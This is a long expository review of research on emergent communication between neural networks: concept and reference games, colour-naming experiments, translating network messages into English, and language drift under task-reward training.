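The first set of pictures used five shapes and six colours. The reference game used the 30 combinations of these, while the set and concept games used 312 concepts, including "blue", "not yellow", "red and not triangle" and "blue or rectangle". Mu and Goodman chose distractors that tested each part of a concept. For "red and triangle", for example, a third of the distractors were triangles of another colour, a third were other red shapes, and a third were neither red nor triangles. The second set contained photographs of birds, and the concepts in the set and concept games were species. In both sets, they held back some concepts for testing.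 They trained five pairs of networks for each game.

Scores from a network's own game are hard to compare, because the set and concept games had more varied concepts. Mu and Goodman therefore also tested every pair on the reference game, without further training:

| Pictures | Training game | Success on new concepts in own game | Adjusted mutual information in own game | Success in reference game | Adjusted mutual information in reference game | Topographic similarity in reference game |
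|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reference | 98% | 0.04 | 98% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Shapes | Set | 87% | 0.59 | 91% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Shapes | Concept | 75% | 0.66 | 83% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Birds | Reference | 89% | 0.05 | 91% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Birds | Set | 78% | 0.17 | 85% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Birds | Concept | 73% | 0.26 | 82% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The last three columns are the fairest comparison, since every pair faced the same kind of task. For shapes, the messages of pairs trained on sets or concepts matched the human concepts far better than those of pairs trained on the reference game, though they chose the right pictures less often. For birds, the improvement was much smaller. Pairs trained on the reference game had apparently learned to describe individual pictures, since they almost completely failed when tested on sets of shapes, at 56 per cent, and did no better than chance when each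 network had its own examples.

In the concept game, senders described red triangles mostly with one string, which Mu and Goodman write as "deeee", and sometimes with "edeee". In the reference game, they used a great variety of messages for different pictures of red triangles.

Mu and Goodman also varied the number of targets. In both games and with both kinds of picture, topographic similarity tended to rise as the sets grew, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.90. They tested the effect of separate views alone by giving each network its own single target. This made the code more systematic for birds but not for shapes. The earlier experiments with pictures of different dogs had equally mixed results, so giving the networks separate views does not reliably make a code more readable.

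Mu and Goodman also ran a standard reference game with one target and tried channels that ranged from 27 possible messages to strings of 20 symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. The overall pattern held, with two exceptions. Some pairs failed to learn the concept game when the channel was very small or very large. With large vocabularies, the set game no longer scored higher than the reference game on adjusted mutual information. These checks strengthen the result, but the same researchers ran them on the same two sets of pictures.

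The set and concept games did not guarantee that the networks would describe each concept fully. In early attempts with shapes, the networks often got stuck at about 83 per cent success because they used colour and ignored shape. To get past this, Mu and Goodman had to make the sender choose symbols at random some of the time. A reader who found a perfectly consistent word for "red" in such a code might not notice that it had no words for shapes.

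To find out whether the codes had anything like the word "and", they used a method called Approximate Compositional Reconstruction:

1. For each basic concept, such as "red", train a small language model to imitate the messages that the sender uses for it.
2. Train another network to take a message for "red" and a message for "triangle" and produce the sender's message for "red and triangle".
3. Ask this network for messages about combinations that it has not trained on, and test whether the receiver picks the right pictures.

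In the concept game, the receiver succeeded 70 per cent of the time with the predicted messages, compared with 84 per cent with the sender's own messages and 56 per cent with messages borrowed from the most similar concept. The sender therefore combined concepts in some regular way, but often not in a way that a person would recognise. For example, the message for "green and triangle" used symbols from the message for "green" and none from the message for "triangle". Mu and Goodman describe the operations as not particularly interpretable. They did not test human readers, and the 70 per cent does not measure what a human reader could do, because a neural network made the predictions.

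Receivers trained with the concept written out in human language, instead of a sender's message, succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time with shapes, so the emergent codes were losing information. With birds, receivers given an English caption for one picture of the species succeeded 79 per cent of the time on familiar species and 71 per cent on new ones. Receivers given codes from the concept game succeeded 88 and 73 per cent of the time, even though the messages matched the species only weakly. A single caption may leave out the feature that matters, but the result shows that a code can work well and still be hard to translate.

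The gains also depend on human categories. The networks invented the messages and learned to apply them to new pictures, but the experimenters had already decided which pictures belonged together. Suppose the targets are a red square and a red circle, and the distractors are a blue square and a blue circle. Only colour separates them, so the game rewards a word for "red". If the experimenters had chosen the red square and the blue circle as targets, the game would have rewarded a word for "red square or blue circle". Mu and Goodman's 312 concepts do not include combinations like that.

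### Saying only what matters

Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022), in *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, asked whether networks would develop general words as well as specific ones. Their sender received a list of an object's attributes and a second list marking which ones mattered. If the object was a red filled circle and only shape mattered, the concept was "circle", and the receiver's target might be a green dotted circle. Each distractor lacked just one of the relevant attributes, so the sender had to mention every relevant attribute.

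The networks learned the game and could often express generalisations they had never practised. With four attributes of eight values each, they succeeded on 94 per cent of these, compared with less than 10 per cent for guessing. Messages about more general concepts were shorter or repeated symbols. In all but one of the object sets, the senders also had one to three symbols that they used often for very general concepts and less often for specific ones. Ohmer and colleagues interpret these as signs that an attribute is irrelevant, somewhat like "of any colour". The reward did not require such a symbol, though the sender's input explicitly marked which attributes were irrelevant.

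Senders often used several messages for the same general concept, so a reader would need to learn synonyms. But a message rarely stood for more than one concept, so someone with a full dictionary could usually translate it.

Ohmer and colleagues suggest that communicating at several levels of detail encourages compositional codes. Their main results support this only indirectly, because they compared the codes with earlier findings on ordinary referential games instead of running a matched game themselves. They also compared two ways of choosing distractors. When the distractors came from all levels of generality, the networks still succeeded but tended to include more irrelevant information in their messages.

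Ohmer and colleagues' results on vocabulary size conflict with those of Kottur and colleagues. With four attributes of eight values each, topographic similarity and both disentanglement scores tended to rise as the vocabulary grew from the minimum to four times the minimum. Ohmer and colleagues attribute this to the code that developed, in which a symbol kept its meaning wherever it appeared in the message. Such a code needs a separate symbol for every value of every attribute. In Mu and Goodman's experiment with shapes, larger channels also raised topographic similarity but lowered adjusted mutual information. A small vocabulary can prevent a sender from giving every object its own number, but it can also leave too few symbols for each to have a fixed meaning, so there is no general reason to expect smaller vocabularies to be more readable.

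### Attention to one part at a time

The design of the networks can matter as much as the game. Many senders compress the whole picture into one list of numbers and produce every symbol from that list. A sender with an attention mechanism keeps a separate list for each region and calculates, for each symbol, how much weight to give each region.

Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky tested this in *Emergent Communication with Attention* (2023), using pictures that each showed two items of clothing on a black background. The ten kinds of item made 45 possible pairs, and the networks trained on 30 of them. Messages had two symbols from a vocabulary of 20, so a sender could use one symbol per item. The comparison networks were a better control than most in this literature, because they had the same parts and the same number of weights but averaged the regions into one list.

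In two standard network designs, when both networks had attention, their codes worked better on new pairs of items and had higher topographic similarity. Attention in only one network did not always help. Better learning in general does not seem to explain the whole gain, because Ri and colleagues found that among pairs of networks that had reached about 75 per cent success in training, those with attention still had more compositional codes. However, they report only the ten pairs of networks with the best results on new items in each condition, so the comparison shows what good runs can achieve but gives little information about a typical run.

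Readers can also inspect attention. Ri and colleagues recorded which item had the most weight when a sender produced each symbol. Some symbols always went with one kind of item. Others covered several kinds, such as one symbol for pullovers, coats and shirts, and another for sandals, sneakers and boots. They call these symbols ambiguous, although "tops" and "shoes" are readable categories. A third group had no consistent focus. When a message contained a symbol from this group, the receiver chose correctly among 45 candidates 27.7 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent overall. This suggests that these symbols reflected poor learning more than a hidden meaning.

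These pictures suited attention unusually well because each item occupied its own part of the picture. Ri and colleagues expect colour and shape to be harder to separate because they occupy the same place. They also acknowledge that researchers still debate whether attention weights explain what a network does.

### New learners and larger populations

In iterated learning, new networks learn a code from examples produced by older networks and then pass it on. Because the examples are limited, each new learner has to work out the code for cases it hasn't seen.

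Suppose a learner sees the messages aa, ab and ba for the red square, the red circle and the blue square. If it treats colour and shape separately, it will produce bb for the blue circle, which preserves a code that used bb for that object. Now suppose the old code instead used bb for the blue square and ba for the blue circle. After seeing aa, ab and bb for the first three objects, the same learner will probably produce bb for the blue circle too. Two objects now share a message, so the networks lose some rounds, and further training changes the code. Over many generations, this favours codes that learners can complete correctly. But a learner that represented objects by colour and by the mixed split, which groups the red square with the blue circle and the red circle with the blue square, would preserve the second code and break the first. Iterated learning therefore makes a code fit the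 learners, and whether it also fits people depends on how similar they are to those learners.

*Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* applies this idea to Kottur and colleagues' game. One version had a single questioner and a single answerer, and another had five of each, with training lasting eight generations. The study reports quite large gains from this process, even in the setting with minimal vocabulary and no memory. Kottur and colleagues had stopped training once the networks made no errors on the training objects, whereas these populations trained for 39,000 or 199,000 passes. Longer training could therefore explain part of any gain over the earlier figures. Separating its effect from that of replacement requires a comparison with networks trained equally long without replacement.

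A larger population could help even without generations, since a private code between two networks is useless with a third partner. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* describes a population in which every network both sends and receives symbols, and none has access to another's internal states. After each round, the receiver learns both to interpret the symbol correctly and to produce it in the same situation. Convention is defined as the probability that two networks would use the same symbol for the same scene. The researchers found that more conventional languages are easier to learn, which would help them spread.

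A convention that a whole population of networks shares may still be unreadable to people, but a human reader would need only one dictionary for the whole population.

### Adding a human anchor

Two other approaches build more of the desired structure into the training objective or the network. Tucker and colleagues (2022) use symbols that are points in a learned space. The sender computes a position in that space, and the program replaces it with the nearest of a limited number of stored points. Symbols that are close together can then have related meanings, unlike ordinary symbols, which are all equally different from one another. Training maximises a weighted sum:

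λ_U × utility + λ_I × informativeness − λ_C × complexity

Utility is success in the task, informativeness is how well a network can rebuild the sender's input from the message, and complexity is how much information the message carries about the input. The three λ's are weights the researcher chooses.

In the four-object game, a single letter can stand for either the colour or the side of the mixed split. The two codes are equally successful at the task and equally complex, but the colour code lets the receiver rebuild the object more accurately, so even a small weight on the second term, informativeness, breaks the tie in favour of colour.

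This kind of training needs no human labels. People influence it through the inputs, which determine what counts as similar, and through the researcher's choice of weights. A person still needs some labelled examples afterwards to find out what the symbols mean. If nearby symbols have related meanings, a few examples might be enough to interpret many symbols. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* groups Tucker and colleagues' work with models in which networks share internal representations or training corrections, which makes the two networks less independent than networks that share neither.

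Supervised concept layers, which Grupen and colleagues (2023) use in multi-agent systems, need far more labelling. Each network has a layer whose outputs must match concepts that people have defined, and it uses those outputs to choose its actions. Training the layer requires the correct value of every concept for each training example. A simulator can supply these values automatically when the concepts are facts such as an object's position. With photographs, someone has to label them or use another model trained on labels.

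| Method | What people supply for training | What the networks settle themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Reference game | Pictures | Categories and messages |
| Three-term objective | Inputs and three weights | Categories and symbols |
| Concept game | Which pictures belong together in each round | Messages for the given concepts |
| Game with relevant attributes | Attributes and which of them matter | Messages for the given concepts |
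| Supervised concept layer | The value of every concept for each example | How to act on the concepts |

In the lower rows, readable categories are weaker evidence about communication because people supplied more of those categories. The same is true of the naming task in the earlier photograph game, where the labels taught the sender human names directly.

Even with full labelling, a concept layer can carry information that people cannot read. If the layer gives "red" a score anywhere between 0 and 1, the network can learn to use the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 to carry information unrelated to colour. A reader would see "red" in both cases. Forcing each score to be exactly 0 or 1 prevents this, but the network then cannot use anything that the list of concepts leaves out.

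## Comparison with human categories, codes and readers

Colour categories are the easiest to compare between networks and people. Researchers can give a network the colours that people named in earlier studies and check whether the boundaries between categories fall in the same places.

### Colour categories with and without communication

Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, asked whether simulated agents would arrive at the same colour categories if each one learned alone. They used populations of ten agents, all with identical perception, and 1,269 painted colour samples. They converted each sample's reflected light into CIELAB, a colour space that approximates human vision with one number for lightness, one for red against green, and one for yellow against blue.

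The agents played two games:

- In the discrimination game, an agent receives four colours and tries to find a category that fits one of them, the topic, and none of the others. If it fails, it adds a category or adjusts an old one.
- In the guessing game, a sender does the same and then sends its word for the category. The receiver points to the colour that best fits the word, and the sender corrects it if necessary. A success strengthens both the word and the category behind it.

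Agents that played only the discrimination game soon succeeded almost every time, but with different categories. Agents that played the guessing game came to agree closely, and their communication succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time. In a third set of simulations, the agents didn't learn at all. The half with the best discrimination scores survived each generation and left mutated copies of themselves. Steels and Belpaeme ran five populations of each kind and measured the average difference between two agents' sets of categories, where 0 means that the sets are identical:

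| How the categories formed | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| Genetic evolution | 0.05 to 0.4 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Learning with communication | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.8 to 6.1 |

The measure tends to fall as agents acquire more categories, so comparisons between rows are rough. But in the last two rows, members of the same population were far more alike than members of different ones, even though every population had the same perception, colours and rules. Communication made the agents within a population agree, but what they agreed on was largely due to chance. A person trying to read one population's words would have much the same difficulty as an agent from another population.

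The painted samples had no natural clusters, so Steels and Belpaeme also took 25,000 pixels from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, and 25,000 from photographs of streets and buildings. When a standard clustering algorithm extracted 11 categories from these colours, the results varied about half as much as they did for randomly spread colours. But the categories were hardly any closer to human ones, with correlations of 0.62 for natural scenes, 0.58 for urban scenes and 0.56 for random colours. Steels and Belpaeme accept that a fuller model of the human body and more varied surroundings might produce a closer match. Still, the result is mild evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for colour and for simple learners.

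Networks can also acquire colour categories without being trained to communicate. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes a network that developed them while learning to recognise objects. The researchers looked for the borders between categories with a matching task like those used on animals. They caution that such a network is a less convincing stand-in for an adult human than an animal or an infant is.

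Several commentators questioned how much simulations of this kind reveal about people. In *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, Jameson objected that the model leaves out much of the variation among people who categorise colours. In *Language and the game of life*, Harnad (2005) argued that colour categories are unrepresentative of categories in general, and that language evolved because it let people acquire new categories through instruction instead of trial and error.

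David Bimler's commentary, printed with Steels and Belpaeme's article, points out that some colour-blind people know that red and green are opposites, yet judge red and green samples to be the most alike. They must have learned the relation from other people, because their own experience contradicts it. The guessing game can't convey how two categories are related. A human reader might therefore be able to learn a category they can't perceive, but probably not from a list matching symbols to objects.

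### Efficient vocabularies and human ones

Later experiments compared networks with the World Color Survey, which records how about 25 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages name 330 colour chips. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) gave a sender the CIELAB numbers for one chip and let it send one of 1,024 words. The receiver then chose between that chip and one distractor. Some pairs of networks trained with distractors that could be fairly close in colour to the sender's chip, while others trained only with distant ones.

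Chaabouni and colleagues compared the 60 successful runs with human languages by drawing 25 words from each trained sender for every colour chip, which showed how consistently the sender named that colour. From these samples they calculated each vocabulary's complexity and accuracy, the two quantities that the information bottleneck trades off. The networks' vocabularies, like human ones, were close to the highest accuracy possible for their complexity. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same range as in human languages, although the 1,024 available words would have allowed much higher complexity.

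The networks stayed within this range even though a more complex vocabulary would have earned more reward. With distractors at least the median distance away, the best pair succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time with a complexity of 2.68 bits. Categories from a clustering algorithm allowed perfect success but needed at least 3.75 bits. Chaabouni and colleagues attribute the networks' simpler codes to discrete words. When they made the messages more continuous, the codes became more complex and eventually stopped being efficient.

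However, vocabularies with a similar balance of complexity and accuracy can have different categories. In the four-object game, a pair of words that divides the objects by colour can have exactly the same complexity and accuracy as a pair that makes the mixed split, so a chart of these two quantities would show both pairs at the same point.

Direct comparisons show that the networks' colour categories only partly match human ones. Chaabouni and colleagues found that the networks' categories, like human ones, tended to be convex, meaning that a colour between two members of a category usually belongs to it too. But they acknowledged that the categories differ to some extent from human ones. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, assigned each colour chip its most common name and used the Rand index to measure how similarly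 two vocabularies divide the chips. Similarity was much higher among human languages, and among the networks' vocabularies, than between the two groups. The similarity between the groups was still consistently above zero, the level for random vocabularies.

Carlsson and colleagues tested whether passing a vocabulary from one generation to the next would bring it closer to human languages. Each generation worked as follows:

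1. A new sender learned colour names from 300 examples that the previous sender had produced.
2. A new receiver learned to interpret this sender's words.
3. The two networks played a colour game together and adjusted to each other. The closer the receiver's guess was to the right colour in CIELAB, the higher their reward.
4. The sender named another 300 colours for the next generation.

They ran this procedure, which combines learning and communication, 100 times for each of nine vocabulary sizes, and also tried learning and communication separately. With both, every vocabulary fell within the human range of complexity, even when 100 words were available. With learning alone, vocabularies tended to be simpler than human ones, and about 6 per cent used the same word for all colours. With communication alone, many were more complex than any human vocabulary in the survey.

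They measured similarity by comparing each vocabulary with the surveyed language it most resembled. This is a lenient test, since most of their random but efficient vocabularies also counted as similar to some language. A more demanding experiment started from the 38 per cent that did not. After many generations of learning and communication, their average dissimilarity to the closest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, below the 0.29 cut-off for counting as similar. So the procedure made vocabularies more like human ones, rather than just preserving an existing resemblance.

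Convexity and ease of learning could not explain the result by themselves. Carlsson and colleagues designed artificial vocabularies to be unlike human ones, dividing the colour chart into equal bands of hue. These vocabularies were still highly convex, and a network could learn them at least as well as human vocabularies.

Another way to get human-like vocabularies is to build the trade-off between informativeness and complexity into training. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) show why task success alone may not be enough, using the example of a passenger who has only two words to help an inattentive driver steer straight. The best code for this task has one word for "straight" and one for "veering". The code that conveys the most information about the wheel's angle divides the circle into two halves,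 which could help with other tasks, such as turning left or right. Tucker and colleagues found that rewarding informativeness helped networks communicate about unfamiliar things, while limiting complexity brought their codes closer to human languages. Limiting complexity had the same effect with photographs, where they compared the networks with English speakers.

The colour experiments had a good deal of human perception built in. Distances in CIELAB reflect how different colours look to people, and both Kågebäck's and Carlsson's games rewarded guesses that were close in that space. Carlsson and colleagues also drew colours with frequencies that Zaslavsky and colleagues had estimated from human naming data. The results show that networks can develop categories fairly similar to human ones when they perceive colours, and need to name them, roughly as people do. Steels and Belpaeme's work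 suggests that this may be fragile. When they replaced CIELAB with CIELUV, another standard model of human colour vision, the clusters moved considerably.

### Translating messages into English

For most subjects there is nothing like the World Color Survey, and a reader who wants to know what a message means needs a translation. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed that a message and an English phrase are good translations of each other if they lead a receiver to the same beliefs. Suppose the sender observes xₐ, the receiver observes x_b, and the message is z. The receiver's belief about the sender's observation is then

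β(z, x_b) = p(xₐ | z, x_b) = p(z | xₐ) p(xₐ, x_b) / Σ p(z | xₐ′) p(xₐ′, x_b)

where the sum runs over everything the sender might have observed. The researcher calculates the same quantity for an English phrase z′, using records of people playing the same game. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs is 0 if they are identical and grows as they move apart. A good translation has a low divergence across the contexts in which the message occurs.

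In the four-object game, suppose the objects are equally likely and the receiver knows nothing else. If the sender uses the letter a for red objects, the receiver gives a probability of one half to each of the two red objects. The word "red" produces the same probabilities, so the divergence is 0. If a instead means "red square or blue circle", the receiver gives one half to each of those two objects. "Red" is then an extremely bad translation, because it rules out the blue circle. "Something", which leaves all four objects equally likely, has a divergence of one bit. The method can only choose phrases that people said in the records, so if they said only "red", "blue", "square", "circle" or "something", it would choose "something", which is true but useless for the game.

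Using many contexts helps to separate meanings that often coincide. If the only candidates are a red square and a blue circle, "red" and "square" lead to the same choice. Steels and Belpaeme describe a similar ambiguity among agents, in which a word can mean "bright" to some and "yellow" to others as long as the brightest object is usually yellow. The difference becomes apparent when the brightest object is blue.

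The formula describes an ideal receiver that knows how the sender chooses its messages. Andreas, Dragan and Klein note that neither people nor networks generally calculate such probabilities explicitly, although earlier research found that both can behave as if they do.

Their method also requires people to play the networks' game, so that there are English phrases to match with the messages. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to do without such pairs. Unlike Concept-Best-Matching, which links single symbols to single concepts, their system produces a full English sentence for each message. They built it in three steps:

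1. They took a language model that had already learned from a large amount of English.
2. They trained it further on the messages from a game, so that it could process both languages.
3. They trained it to repair damaged sentences and messages, and to translate in both directions so that a text translated there and back came out the same.

The English in the later steps came from captions for MSCOCO, a collection of about 117,000 photographs with five captions each. The networks used photographs from the same collection but never received the captions, and the translation system had no information about which caption belonged with which message.

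The sender described one photograph in six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver chose among ten photographs. Levy and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the distractors. They evaluated the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference text, and with a CLIP score, which measures how well a sentence fits a picture. For BLEU, the reference was the best match among the photograph's five captions.

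| Distractors when the target is a giraffe | Receiver's success | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any photographs | 80.2% | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Photographs from nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| Other animals | 77.4% | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Other giraffes | 70.5% | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Untrained networks, for comparison | 13.6% | 0.1 | 0.151 |

The translations were fluent and often named the main object in the photograph. The same method scored 5.7 on BLEU when translating Chinese captions into English, which was lower than its score for the networks' messages. Levy and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had fewer Chinese captions than messages. Whatever the reason, the lower score for captions, which certainly have a meaning, shows that BLEU is a poor guide to how much meaning a translation has recovered.

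The CLIP scores are less encouraging, because the translations covered only about 18 to 29 per cent of the distance between the untrained baseline and the photographs' real captions, which scored 0.29. The standard errors, about 0.02, are too large to rank the four games or to be sure that the translations beat the baseline.

Much of the apparent meaning could come from the English captions. A system that has learned what MSCOCO captions are like can write a plausible one about a man on a surfboard regardless of the message, and it will share some phrases with the real caption by chance. Pairing each fluent translation with the wrong photograph and recalculating the scores would be a better control for this than the untrained networks, because the translations of their messages barely resembled captions.

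Translating messages into captions and back does not ensure that the captions are right either. A system that always turned messages about giraffes into captions about trains, and vice versa, could still recover every message perfectly. Only similarities between the two languages as a whole, such as how often symbols and words occur and which occur together, can favour the right pairing.

In the game with other giraffes as distractors, saying "giraffe" is useless because every candidate contains one. Levy and colleagues suspect that the senders relied on low-level features such as camera angle, background and the size of the object. Yet the translations scored higher on BLEU than those from the game with random distractors. One possible explanation is that giraffes tend to appear against certain backgrounds, and the translation system filled in the animal. If so, the English would misstate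 the message even though it described the photograph correctly.

Levy and colleagues also report that the system sometimes added things that were not in the picture, such as "and a mouse" at the end of one description. They attribute this to the narrow range of caption lengths in its training. They also trained several pairs of networks on the same game from different starting points, and found almost no correlation between pairs in how well the system translated messages about the same photographs. They conclude that each pair had developed its own language. The result would also fit if the system's success on any one photograph were largely luck.

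As a more direct test, they propose that future work translate a message into English and back, then have the original receiver act on the result. This would show whether the English preserves what the receiver needs, but not whether the English is true, since a translation that consistently swapped "giraffe" and "train" in both directions would still pass.

### A learned code against a designed one

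Researchers can also give networks a human-designed code and compare it with one the networks develop themselves. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026) did this with two agents on a five-by-five grid. The agents started in fixed corners, and both had to stand on the treasure at the same time. Each agent received its own position and the treasure's but not its partner's, and could send one of four symbols at every step.

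Zhang trained ten pairs of agents for 500 rounds in each of two conditions. In one, the agents learned what to send, while in the other a fixed rule chose the symbol according to which of four quadrants the treasure was in, relative to the sender. In the last 100 rounds, pairs with a learned code needed 28.7 steps on average, and pairs with the fixed rule needed 43.2, about 50 per cent more. Zhang attributes the gap to forcing a network's computations into a code designed by people.

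To test whether the learned symbols were readable, Zhang trained a probe to predict the sender's situation from them. It was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent for the fixed rule. The learned symbols therefore had some relation to the situations the experimenter had in mind. The probe could not show whether they followed some other rule that a person might have understood, such as "wait" or "nearly there", and no person tried to read them.

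The difference in speed is weak evidence about human-readable codes in general:

- The fixed code was a single rule for four quadrants, and it may simply have been a poor choice for the task. A different rule that people can read just as easily might have worked better.
- Zhang trained the two groups separately. No pair learned its own code and then had to switch to the designed one, although this switch was the central idea of the original thought experiment.
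- The task does not require communication. An agent that has access to the treasure's position can walk straight there and wait, and no square is more than eight steps from a corner. Even allowing for the random moves that training included, pairs that took 28.7 steps were playing badly. Without a condition that had no messages, we can't tell whether either code helped.

Zhang also takes the learned symbols' reported entropy of 2.6 bits as a sign of a richer code, but that figure can't be right, because the entropy of four symbols is at most 2 bits. Since two of them made up 77 per cent of the messages, the true figure could hardly have been above 1.8 bits.

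### Experiments with people

Very few studies have tested whether people can read or learn a code that networks developed. Levy and colleagues scored their translations automatically, Zhang used a probe, and the colour experiments compared networks with existing records. Lazaridou and colleagues asked people to interpret a sender's words, but that sender had also learned English names for objects. Researchers have taught chess grandmasters concepts from a game-playing network, but that network was not trained to communicate.

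In *Collaborative meaning-making* (Kouwenhoven, 2025), 23 pairs of people played a coordination game without any ordinary means of communication, so they had to invent signals from their actions in the game. Only 11 pairs developed a reliable system. These pairs first settled on one convention, then used it as common ground for adding more. Pairs did better when the two players differed in how they responded to unpredictable situations, though this finding needs repeating because the sample was so small. The failures show that people who share a language and have similar senses may still not understand each other's new signals.

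People can also make a code more human by passing it on. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2013), which Carlsson and colleagues describe, the first person learned a random set of colour categories, and each later person learned from the one before. After several steps, the categories resembled those in the World Color Survey. People who passed on a network's code in this way might gradually change it to suit themselves, but the resulting code would not be evidence that the original was readable.

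Kouwenhoven ran similar experiments with large language models, which learned an artificial vocabulary with no structure and then used it to play a referential game with each other. The vocabularies became more structured over several rounds, and those with more structure were easier to extend to new objects. Passing the vocabularies through generations of models made them easier to learn. This resembles what happens with people, except that some labels came to cover several meanings, and over the generations the models tended to make labels longer than necessary.

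Models may not share other human preferences at all. Most people match the made-up word "bouba" with a round shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. Kouwenhoven tested four models that process both images and text, and found limited evidence of this preference in two of them, CLIP and GPT-4o, but it disappeared in a larger set of tests. A person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word could rely on such associations, and would be misled if the model did not share them.

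In the last experiment, people played either with other people or with Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The sample sizes were 30 for the human pairs and 15 for the mixed ones. Kouwenhoven reports that pairs in every condition developed shared vocabularies and communicated reliably. Vocabularies from pairs of models differed slightly from those of human pairs, while those from mixed pairs were closer to the human ones.

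This is encouraging for cooperation between people and machines, though the mixed sample was small. The people helped to create the vocabulary and could steer it towards what they found easy to use. The model had also learned from a lot of human writing before the game, so the two players already had much in common. A person trying to understand the finished code of two networks that had never encountered human language would have neither advantage.

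## Models that start with human language and are trained for task success

When a network starts with English, people can read its words, but a reward for task success alone doesn't require those words to keep their usual meanings. A sender and a receiver can swap the meanings of two English words and still succeed at the task, just as they could with two invented symbols.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured how a network's English changed when it was trained on a translation game. The sender translated a French sentence into English, and the receiver translated that English into German. Both networks had already been trained on ordinary translation examples. Lee and colleagues then trained them together on picture captions, rewarding the sender when its English made the correct German more probable for the receiver. They kept the correct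 English captions out of this training and used them only to measure the change.

Language drift is the loss of ordinary meaning or grammar when a model that began with human language is trained for task success. In one case, the receiver's German improved from 16.3 to 24.5 on BLEU, a translation score, while the sender's English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One sender began to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions about children, although nothing in its training data linked the two words. The receiver still translated "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" into the correct German for a child sitting on a rock.

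In the best-known case, described in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Facebook researchers trained bots on human negotiations and then trained them to maximise their own goals, which made them much better negotiators. In some exchanges, the bots produced lines such as "Balls have zero to me to me to me to me". Facebook's Dhruv Batra explained that the reward had not required English. The researchers then changed the training to encourage human-like language because they wanted people to be able to follow it. Newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented a language only they understood. The repetition may have carried some information, such as a quantity, but it is poor evidence of a rich private language.

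### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift. Their examples come from a referential game with one distractor that uses cartoon scenes of two children called Mike and Jenny. Most of their senders were first trained on human captions to describe pictures.

- Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. One sender produced "it is camping camping", and went on repeating the last word.
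- Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. Another sender produced "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground.
- Pragmatic drift is a gap between how a person and the trained receiver interpret a message. In one round, Mike wore a hat in both pictures. The sender produced "Mike has a hat", and the receiver still chose the right picture, while a person could only guess.

Structural drift is the easiest to detect, because a separate language model gives broken sentences a low probability. A captioning model can detect semantic drift by checking how well the words fit the picture. Neither check would flag "Mike has a hat", which is fluent and true.

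To study pragmatic drift by itself, Lazaridou and colleagues had a sender choose among captions that people had written for the target. When training changed only how the sender chose, people identified the target 92 per cent of the time and the trained receiver did so 88 per cent of the time. When training could also change how both networks processed images, the receiver's success rose to 96 per cent, while people's fell to 88 per cent. The captions were still true English sentences, but they had apparently taken on extra meaning for the networks. In the hat example, the researchers suggest that this extra meaning could have been a yellow hat, or merely the brightness of the pixels.

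### Keeping words attached to their meanings

Lee and colleagues tried to stop the drift by adding two terms to the reward. The first was the probability of the English sentence under a separate language model, to encourage fluency. The second was how well a pretrained image-retrieval model could match the sentence to the captioned picture, to encourage sentences that fit the scene. For the BLEU scores in the table, the language model was trained on WikiText103, a general text collection.

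| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Receiver only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task reward and images | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task reward and language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task reward, language model and images | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Adding images alone did little to restore the English. Adding the language model restored much more, but fluent sentences could still lose content. In one example, an old man in a black jacket became a man in a jacket, and the German also left out the colour. With both the images and the language model, Lee and colleagues found no substitutions like "punk" for "child".

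Images added two points to the language model's effect, which is about as much as results vary between training runs. However, English also improved by about one point when the researchers added images to each of three other language models, so the benefit is probably real but small.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same translation game but needed neither images nor a separate language model during training. Their method repeats four steps:

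1. Copy the current sender and receiver.
2. Train the two copies together for task success, but only for a short time.
3. Have the copied sender produce English messages, and train the original sender to imitate them.
4. Let the original receiver adjust to the original sender.

Limited practice should favour regular patterns over odd new habits, as in other iterated learning. In most rounds, a language model assigned a higher probability to the imitator's English than to the English the imitator had learned from. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level.

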